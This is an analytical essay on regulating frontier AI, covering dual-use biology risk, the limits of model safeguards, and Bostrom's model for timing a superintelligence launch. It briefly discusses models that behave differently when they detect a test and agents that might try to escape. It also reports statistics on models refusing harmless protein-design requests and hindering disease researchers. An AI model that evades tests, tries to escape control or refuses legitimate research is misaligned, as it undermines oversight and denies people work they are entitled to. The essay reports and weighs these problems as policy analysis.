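The comparison with drug approval fails in one respect, which is that AI can do harm before it is sold. A new drug in a laboratory rarely hurts strangers, but an AI model can attack another company's computers while its developers are still testing it. Requiring approval before sale therefore isn't enough, and the regulator's power over drug trials is a closer parallel. AI tests are also harder to trust than drug trials, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a pill has the same effect whether or not the patient is in a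 trial.

Tests can also miss rare failures. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that completes 3,000 realistic test tasks without trying to escape probably tries less than once in 1,000 tasks. But if customers give it a million tasks a day, it could still make nearly 1,000 attempts a day, and one success might be enough to cause a catastrophe. No practical number of tests could rule that out, so a regulator would also need evidence about why the model behaves as it does, which researchers can't yet reliably provide.

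Disasters have shaped much of medicine's regulation. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thousands of babies were born with severe limb defects after their mothers took thalidomide for morning sickness, and Britain then tightened its drug regulation. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column in The Irish Times, suggests that AI regulation might also tighten after a disaster that people survive, but argues for taking precautions first. Companies could stop selling thalidomide once doctors recognised the harm, but a government can't recall every copy of an AI model once its weights have spread.

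Copying medicine's timetable would be different from copying its burden of proof. Successful drugs spend about ten years in trials and review, while OpenAI released at least four Critical models in under three months. Even a one-year review of each model would be a severe form of pacing. If regulators also had to approve every large training run, and wouldn't until somebody could show that the resulting model would be safe, the rule would amount to a halt.

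## Biological knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons

A regulator approving AI models one at a time would find biology especially hard to judge, because medicine and weapons rely on much of the same knowledge. To design a vaccine, scientists study how a virus infects people and how it might escape the immune system. An attacker could use the same findings to make the virus more dangerous. Knowledge and tools that can serve both purposes are called dual-use.

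The best experiment so far found that models from mid-2025 gave beginners little or no help in completing laboratory work. Anthropic thinks its 2026 models could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it removed the safeguards. Those safeguards already hinder legitimate research.

### Telling a scientist from an attacker

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) reports that five of the cases involved biology. In one, a researcher outside the United States used Claude to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. That research could help scientists recognise a natural strain that might start a pandemic, or help somebody create such a strain.

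Anthropic banned the accounts but said it didn't know whether the researchers meant harm. If they didn't, the company may have slowed work that protects people. Another case involved gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, at a military institution. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, found the research concerning but couldn't tell whether anyone wanted a weapon, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

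Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the report before publication, said it supported the fear that bad actors are covertly trying to use AI. Her claim goes further than Anthropic's account, which doesn't establish that any of the researchers was a bad actor.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people do the practical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The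 virus was harmless, and doctors use it in gene therapy.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

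They also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, which suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. On the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference barely within what chance could explain.

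The models' test scores had suggested a larger effect. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, had beaten 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. But beginners often couldn't get accurate answers out of the models or tell which answers were wrong, much like the people in the Oxford experiment on medical advice. Both groups of beginners rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

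The trial is decent evidence that the models of 2025 couldn't turn a typical beginner into a virologist in eight weeks. It can't rule out that the models gave beginners a modest advantage, and it didn't test trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, which made the work easier in that respect than a real attack.

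The results also come from models that are now several generations old. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes how quickly opinions changed even before the trial. In December 2024, a review by researchers from several universities and companies concluded that existing models posed no immediate biological risk. By April 2025, OpenAI was warning that its models were close to its "High" level.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

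Anthropic judges its models against two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which would normally require rare expertise.

Anthropic's June 2026 safety report, *Claude Fable 5*, also covers the company's more powerful model, Mythos 5. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

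The finding depends partly on how Anthropic words the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer wording, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But Mythos 5 may be a model that gives a capable team a lot of help without replacing its best scientists, and such a model seems to fit the old description better than the new one.

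*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Most of that evidence comes from experts, possibly fewer than ten, who worked with the model and judged its ideas and advice. Only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. On one automated test, the reviewers estimate that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with a larger budget. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed any independent check of this finding, although it arranged outside reviews for some other risks.

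Expert judgement is a reasonable way to assess a danger that nobody can test directly. But the opinions of a few experts chosen by the developer are weak support for such an important decision, especially when the developer admits that the answer is becoming less clear.

### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. They estimated the chance that a catastrophe would occur by 2030. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

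| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |

Neither row gives the chance of a biological attack. The first combines every kind of weapon with cyberattacks, and the second includes deception and AI systems that copy themselves. A cyberattack could pass the $100 billion damage mark without killing anyone, and Amodei has warned of a network of hijacked computers that could do even more damage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* put the two 12% figures in an article about killer pathogens, so readers could easily mistake them for the risk of a pandemic.

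The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, so they may have given high estimates too readily. Forecasters in earlier tournaments estimated chances of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people. The survey is better evidence that experts take AI-assisted weapons seriously than of how likely such weapons are.

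Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks are extremely rare, even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related sciences a year. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Evidently very few people with the skills to carry out such an attack want to do so.

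That is also why wider access to the skills would matter. As a hypothetical example, if one person in ten million would release a dangerous pathogen if able to, and 100,000 people are able to, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If AI gave 50 million people the ability, the expected number would be five, without anyone becoming more violent. The 2025 trial suggests that AI was nowhere near giving that many people the ability, but a much better model could change this without any warning from past attacks.

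### Filters and the research they block

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run a separate filter that checks questions and answers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said its protections narrowly targeted certain weapons tasks. The newest models refuse far more. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Claude Fable 5 rejects all dual-use biology questions, although vaccine research often relies on the same methods.

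In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models refuse protein-design requests. They wrote 47 sets of three requests, keeping the task the same within each set and changing only the target. The first target was an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a serious pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The 19 models they tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the requests.

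Only a third of the requests had a harmless target. The strictest model refused 94.6% of them overall, so even if it refused everything in the other two groups, it must also have refused about 84% of the harmless ones. Refusing the riskiest group also hinders medical research, since a protein that binds to a toxin might become an antidote. Three other models failed to refuse even the 15 extra requests that any model should refuse.

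A model can refuse many requests without being good at spotting danger. Weidener and colleagues also scored each model on how well it distinguished risky requests from harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would score zero. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching risky requests, so it was probably refusing more harmless ones. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models cited the same safety policy, which suggests an automatic rule more than a judgement about each request.

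Refusals do the most damage in automated research, where a model runs steps in sequence and a single refusal stops the project. If a model had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing each step, about 60% of ten-step projects would finish. Weidener and colleagues, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, complain that one provider's model did routine work well in the same week that another's refused it.

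Claude's restrictions also interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. OpenAI executives have reportedly been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because drug researchers and health workers depend on the answers.

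Even an accurate filter would refuse many honest people, because attackers are rare. Suppose a model gets a million legitimate biology questions in a month and 100 dangerous ones. A filter that stops 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly refuses 1% of the others would block 95 dangerous questions and 10,000 legitimate ones. The filter could still be worthwhile if one answer might contribute to a pandemic, but the wrongful refusals would mostly affect scientists who study infectious disease.

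### Vetted access, missing data and DNA orders

A company could reduce this problem by checking who is asking. *BioTIER*, by Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts biological questions into three groups. Models would refuse the most dangerous group for nearly everyone, answer the second for researchers whose identity and work have been checked, and always answer the third. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions that developers can use to test whether their models follow this scheme.

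Students, new companies and hospitals in poor countries might lack the expected paperwork, so vetting would help them less than it would an established vaccine laboratory. Vetting is also better at checking credentials than intentions. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would probably have passed vetting.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Marshall and colleagues recommend this for the material they class as most dangerous, which they consider a tiny fraction of biology. The Arc Institute went further with Evo 2 and left out the viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Users can't prompt a model to reveal something it never learned. But the omission makes Evo 2 less useful for research on those viruses, and since anyone can download the model, a skilled user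 could train it on the missing data.

DNA screening works at a later stage, when companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, this stage matters because models and biological data become a physical threat only in combination with manufacturing. Screening therefore offers some protection whichever model an attacker used, including one with no filters. It burdens medicine only slightly, mainly with some delay and paperwork for unusual orders.

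Screening still has gaps. The physician Céline Gounder (2026, in *Anthropic report*) argues that the United States relies on companies such as Anthropic to block risky work voluntarily and lacks adequate rules on DNA orders and dangerous experiments. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns that AI could help people evade screening, so screening tools will have to improve.

In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell by about two thirds, to 0.4%, if DNA screening were compulsory and models resisted attempts to get around their safeguards. These are opinions about a hypothetical situation, and they don't separate the effect of screening from that of model safeguards. Still,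 they suggest that much of the extra risk is avoidable without withholding AI from biologists.

### What AI does for defence

Some scientists worry that restrictions will cause more deaths than they prevent. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports alarming answers from several chatbots, but also a concern that tighter limits would slow drug discovery. Brian Hie, who worked on the Stanford virus experiment, says newer versions of Evo could produce proteins that help fight cancer, or new toxins.

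The clearest defensive success is still baricitinib, the arthritis pill that BenevolentAI proposed for Covid-19. The evidence on using AI to detect outbreaks is more mixed. The Canadian company BlueDot, which uses AI to scan news reports, alerted its customers to unusual pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, but ProMED, a mailing list edited by people, had posted about it the day before.

Defenders may gain less from faster design than attackers do, because vaccine makers must also recruit volunteers, prove that a vaccine is safe and persuade the public to accept it, while attackers can skip these steps. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, so better AI could have saved little time before testing began. AI might help more by designing vaccines against whole families of viruses, so that companies could test the vaccines before an outbreak.

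This difference weakens the claim that better models will automatically protect people from those who misuse them. The claim could still be right if governments pay for the testing and production, because defenders have far more scientists and money than attackers and can use AI openly.

### Three ways to release a model

A developer with a model that is very good at biology could let anyone download it, offer it online with filters and vetted access, or keep it for its own use.

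| | Open release | Filters and vetted access | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratories | Full use, even with secret data | Nearly full use after checks | No use |
| Students, small firms and poorer countries | Full use if they can afford the computing | Many refusals and delays | No use |
| Patients | The most research and the greatest exposure to an attack | Most of the research, with less exposure | Later treatments, with the least exposure |
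| Unskilled attackers | Gain the most | Gain only if they get round the filters | Gain nothing |
| State weapons programmes | Gain | May gain through false identities or theft | Gain only through theft |
| The developer | Gives up control and some sales | Sells access but pays for checks | Loses sales but can develop its own drugs |

Open release is best for medicine as long as the model adds little to what an attacker could already do. But unlike the other policies, it can't be reversed, and users can remove the model's safeguards. A developer that isn't sure how dangerous its model is should therefore start with filters and loosen them later.

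For a model at CB-1, the added danger is real but probably modest. Filters and vetted access look like the best compromise there, especially if the filters become better at recognising harmless work. If a model clearly reached CB-2, a single failure of the filters could be disastrous. The developer could reasonably keep such a model from the public and let a few outside scientists use it under supervision, which would preserve some of the medical benefit.

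Each developer's choice about filters also matters less as open models improve. If an open model reaches the same ability a year after a filtered one, the filters will have delayed attackers' access by a year and subjected honest users to a year of refusals. The delay is much more useful if governments use that time to make DNA screening compulsory.

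## Weighing lives lost to delay against the chance of catastrophe

Holding back a powerful model gives governments and safety researchers more time, but some people it might have helped will die waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to work out how long the wait should be. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He now finds that launching superintelligence fairly soon could be in the interests of people alive today, even at a high risk of extinction.

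That result depends mainly on how much longer people would live. Bostrom assumes about 1,400 years on average, which puts the break-even risk of extinction at 97%. If superintelligence added only two years, the break-even risk would be about 5%.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. Bostrom thinks heart surgery is a better comparison. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. It can make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but every day of waiting carries a small risk.

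Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. But a year's delay would cause that many deaths only if superintelligence would soon prevent nearly all of them. Delaying a better cancer drug by a year would cause far fewer.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On that view, extinction is bad because it kills 8 billion people, and the loss of everyone who might have been born later doesn't count. He leaves the question of future generations for later work.

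### Where the 97% limit comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have 40 years left to live on average. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the result.

The 1,400-year figure is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would produce treatments that keep everyone that healthy permanently. Someone whose yearly chance of dying stayed at 0.07% would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. He considers this estimate conservative because it assumes that accidents, infections and suicide would still kill people as often as they kill young adults today.

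If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, the launch raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* has to be below about 97%. The general rule is

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40), and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). The terms *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> measure how good a year of life is before and after that launch. The limits below for 60 and 1,400 years appear in the edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted for online discussion, and the limit for 42 years follows from the same rule.

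| Average years left after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking | If life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5% | 52% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

Even a cure for every cancer would probably add only a few years to average life expectancy, because people who escaped cancer would later die of something else. AI's medical achievements so far therefore belong in the first row at best. Reaching the last row would require a treatment for ageing itself, which nobody has come close to developing. The working paper calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. The online edition calls it "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

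However, even a small chance of radical life extension can dominate the result. If a successful launch had a 1% chance of leaving everyone with 1,400 years to live and otherwise added two years, people would have about 56 years left on average, and the limit would be 28%. Anyone who distrusts calculations in which a small chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else has reason to distrust this one.

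Slow clinical trials make little difference to the limit. If the treatments took ten years to reach people, then at the model's death rate about 22% would die before receiving them, but the limit would fall only to 96%.

### When another year of waiting pays

Developers could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of extinction, and consider what happens if everyone waits a year:

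- One person in 40 dies of ordinary causes. Each had an 80% chance of another 1,400 years, so the average loss across the whole population is 0.025 × 0.8 × 1,400 = 28 years.
- People live through that year before facing the launch, a gain of about one year each.
- Each percentage point by which the risk falls adds 0.01 × 1,400 = 14 years.

The safety work has to make up for a net loss of 27 years, so waiting is worthwhile if that work lowers the risk by more than 27/14, or about 1.9, percentage points.

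The same answer follows from Bostrom's formula for average life-years if the launch happens after *t* years:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*<sub>1</sub>

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second counts the years afterwards, for those who survive both the wait and the launch, whose risk at that time is *p*(*t*). Differentiating shows that *E* keeps rising as long as *p* falls each year by more than

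*m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*) − *m*<sub>1</sub>

| Risk of launching now | Fall in risk that justifies another year | As a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 points | More than all of it |
| 5% | 2.3 points | 46% |
| 20% | 1.9 points | 10% |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 2% |
| 95% | 0.05 points | 0.06% |

A full year's wait isn't worthwhile at a 1% risk of catastrophe, because even removing the risk completely would save fewer life-years than would be lost during the wait. If the risk is 95%, almost any progress on safety justifies waiting, since few of the people who die in the meantime would have survived the launch. Huang sees no chance that AI will end the world by 2030, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, so they could agree on the formula and still disagree completely about what to do.

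Bostrom's model probably overstates how many people would die because of a short delay. At its yearly death rate of 1 in 40, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. The rate produces a reasonable average lifespan, but it doesn't account for most people alive today being fairly young and likely to die decades from now. At the actual death rate of about 0.75%, if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, another year's delay is justified if it lowers that risk by only about 0.5 percentage points. The required reduction would grow as today's population aged, so the correction matters most for delays of a few years.

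The answer also depends on how much life superintelligence would add. If the risk were 1% and superintelligence added only two years of life, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 0.09 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points on Bostrom's assumption.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also calculates the best total delay if safety research cuts the remaining risk by a steady percentage each year. These results assume 10%. Each row after the first adds one assumption to the row above.

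| What the model includes | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

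Discounting gives less weight to benefits further in the future. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as one today, so most of the 1,400 years add little. In the simple choice between now and never, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also makes delay easier to justify. At a 20% risk, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.9 without discounting.

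If life would be better after the launch, that favors launching sooner, because people who wait spend longer in the worse life. If the improvement is large enough, discounting the future also becomes a reason to hurry, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

Risk aversion further lengthens the wait. Few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Drawing on studies of how people value length of life, Bostrom uses a formula that treats 1,400 years as about 14 times as valuable as 40 years, instead of 35 times. In the table, this adds one to two years to the delay when the initial risk is 20% or more.

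The case for an early launch is stronger when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work. The longest delays occur when the risk is high and falls slowly. With a 95% risk and safety progress of 1% a year, Bostrom's formula for the simplest model gives a delay of about 31 years. His table lists 14.3 years, apparently by mistake.

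Even after these delays, the risk at launch is high. In the simplest model, with 10% progress a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, whether it started at 20%, 50% or 80%. With 50% progress a year, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 3%, because each extra month lowers the risk much more.

### Why Bostrom favours a short pause late in development

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once developers have a superintelligent system ready to launch. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems. At that point, they can test the system itself and use its abilities in their own work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

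Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and researchers with access to the finished system can reduce it by 70% a year. A six-month pause at that stage would lower the risk to about 11%. If the same researchers could reduce it by only 5% a year before the system existed, an earlier six-month pause would lower it to 19.5%, though about the same number of people would die during either pause.

Bostrom advises developers to reach the capability quickly, then pause, usually for a few months to a few years, before using it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, developers should speed up at first to reach the most productive period of safety research sooner. He would use test results to decide when to end the pause.

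This plan requires developers to keep a finished superintelligence harmless while they study it. The attack on Hugging Face suggests how hard that could be. If much of the danger comes before launch, hurrying to build the system also brings that danger forward. Bostrom concedes that near-superintelligent systems could make the world more dangerous by helping people build weapons or by provoking a war, but in his models the AI catastrophe itself can happen only at launch.

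The tests would also have to be more precise than the ones he describes. He expects them to identify clearly terrible systems but not to distinguish reliably between a 10% and a 20% risk. The decision to wait another year can depend on a difference of one or two percentage points.

Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects, and a temporary halt could become permanent. He considers a voluntary delay by the leading developer less dangerous, because it ends when a competitor catches up, probably within months.

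### How better medicine could justify a longer wait

A delay would lead to fewer deaths if the death rate were lower. Bostrom imagines that researchers become confident they can slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. People's risk of dying during a 50-year wait would then be about the same as over 9.5 years today, because they would face the present death rate for five years and a tenth of it for the other 45. If the death rate in his formula fell to a tenth of its present level, a fall in launch risk of only 0.13 percentage points would justify delaying another year when that risk is 20%.

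This favours halting frontier training while narrow medical AI continues, as many campaigners want. Even if the treatments didn't exist yet, more people alive now could expect to survive until a later, safer launch, provided the treatments could be reliably expected.

Bostrom doubts that death rates will fall much in the near future, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world. The record of AI-designed drugs supports him. But he never estimates the chance of an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence, although he says this possibility could lengthen the best delay considerably. His model also assumes that anti-ageing treatments would follow immediately from a successful launch of superintelligence, but slow trials could also hold back those treatments in the first years.

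### Why some economists accept far less risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a title that uses a nickname for the probability that AI destroys humanity, Growiec and Prettner (2026) asked how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept for faster economic growth. In one of their main examples, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. Under those assumptions, the planner should reject any immediate extinction risk above 0.28%. Their text gives this figure as 0.0028%, but their table lists it as the fraction 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

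The benefit in this model is higher consumption, not longer life. Growiec and Prettner measure the value of consuming *C* as

*u*(*C*) = (*C*<sup>1−*θ*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *θ*)

where *θ* is the degree of risk aversion. A higher *θ* means that extra consumption loses its value more quickly. At 1.5, the value can never exceed 2, however rich people become. At exactly 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, which grows without limit.

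| Risk aversion (*θ*) | Highest immediate extinction risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour support such values. They caution that nobody knows whether a number that measures how people spread their spending over time also applies to how humanity should treat extinction.

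The 0.28% limit also depends on how well off people already are. The model measures consumption in multiples of the subsistence level, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. That figure looks like a yearly amount in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people consuming that much already have 99.5% of the greatest possible value, so even unlimited wealth could add almost nothing. If they consumed 100 times the subsistence level, the limit would be about 6%, which is more than 20 times the published figure but still far below Bostrom's 97%.

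The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to keep using it. For example, a 1% yearly risk compounds to about 33% over 40 years. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones found that a planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

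Longer life explains much of the gap between the two limits. A second house may add little to a rich person's life, but another healthy year can be worth as much as the one before. With Bostrom's lifespans and Growiec and Prettner's discount rate, the limit is 44% even without economic growth. Someone who would refuse a 1% risk of extinction to become richer could consistently accept a larger risk to avoid dying of old age.

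The planner also treats humanity as something that continues when individuals die. Growiec and Prettner note that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than of human extinction, because their children and other people can live on after them. On Bostrom's person-affecting view, extinction is only the sum of individual deaths.

### People who don't exist yet

The most far-reaching objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes Bostrom's earlier estimate that the future could hold far more than 10<sup>23</sup> human lives. If those lives count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 10<sup>14</sup> lives on average, more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today.

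Ordinary deaths then hardly affect the best launch date. The main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else, such as nuclear war, destroys humanity first. If that chance were 0.1% a year and launching carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it cut the launch risk by more than 0.08 percentage points, instead of 1.9.

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom published the calculation favouring speed and postponed the one favouring caution. Häggström fears policymakers will take Bostrom's paper as a guide. Bostrom has replied to readers that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, and that studying one part of ethics at a time is normal in philosophy. That is a good defence of the paper as philosophy, but it also means nobody should use the paper alone to decide when to launch.

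*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* offers a different reply, that the argument from future lives was about disasters that would end all intelligent life on Earth, such as a massive asteroid strike, whereas an AI that killed humanity might survive and create others like itself. This reply works only if those systems would have lives worth caring about, and nobody knows whether they would.

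Even a modest concern for future people, well short of counting them fully, greatly changes how long it makes sense to wait. One reader adapted Bostrom's simplest model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they could wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

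### Fairness between young and old

An average can hide sharp conflicts of interest between old and young people. Suppose launching advanced AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying within a year should want to wait a year only if the delay cuts that risk by more than 4.7 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old, with a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, would gain slightly from waiting even if the risk didn't fall at all.

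Bostrom acknowledges the conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and many of them can't wait for better odds. He says grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but thinks younger people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out.

Another idea of fairness, that everyone deserves about 70 years of life before anyone gets more, favors a longer wait. An early launch would risk children's ordinary lifespans partly to extend the lives of people who have already had theirs. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years after 70 seem less valuable mainly due to illness and loneliness, which a successful launch could relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining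 year of life for excellent health.

The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show who has the stronger claim. An 80-year-old and a ten-year-old may both badly want another 60 years, but many people would think it worse for the child to miss them.

The model also assumes that everyone receives the treatment. If only one person in 100 received it, average life expectancy would still rise at any extinction risk below about 25%, even though the other 99 would face the same risk and gain nothing.

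### Who would have to agree

A launch that might kill everyone differs from a heart operation because nobody could opt out of it. Häggström thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because then one person's refusal would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper. Judging by the American poll that the Future of Life Institute cited, a majority might well refuse.

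Opponents of a halt could answer that nobody asks dying patients to consent to a delay either. This is a fair objection to a permanent ban, which would be irreversible for everyone who died under it. It is a weaker objection to a pause of a year or two, because most people who wanted to take the risk could still take it later, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction.

In practice, a few political leaders and company executives would probably choose the launch date. Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually willing to gamble with humanity's survival, and that competition might push them to do so even if they weren't. Knowing the best launch date for the average person therefore would not help much in predicting their choice.

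### Values other than a longer life

Häggström also doubts that most people want to maximise their years of life. He guesses that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill. But people also care about their children's futures, and many want humanity to continue after they die, so a model that counts only the length and quality of their own lives leaves out much of what they value.

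Some outcomes may be worse than death. For example, a small group that controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else alive in servitude. Bostrom's calculations include launches that succeed and launches that kill people, but not launches that lead to something worse than death.

The hardest case for the simple rule arises because Bostrom, in a footnote, allows *x* to stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years each would then pass, because 0.04 × 1,400 is 56, more than 40. Nearly everyone would call that launch monstrous, yet it would leave about 320 million people to carry on, while a 96% chance of extinction would probably leave nobody.

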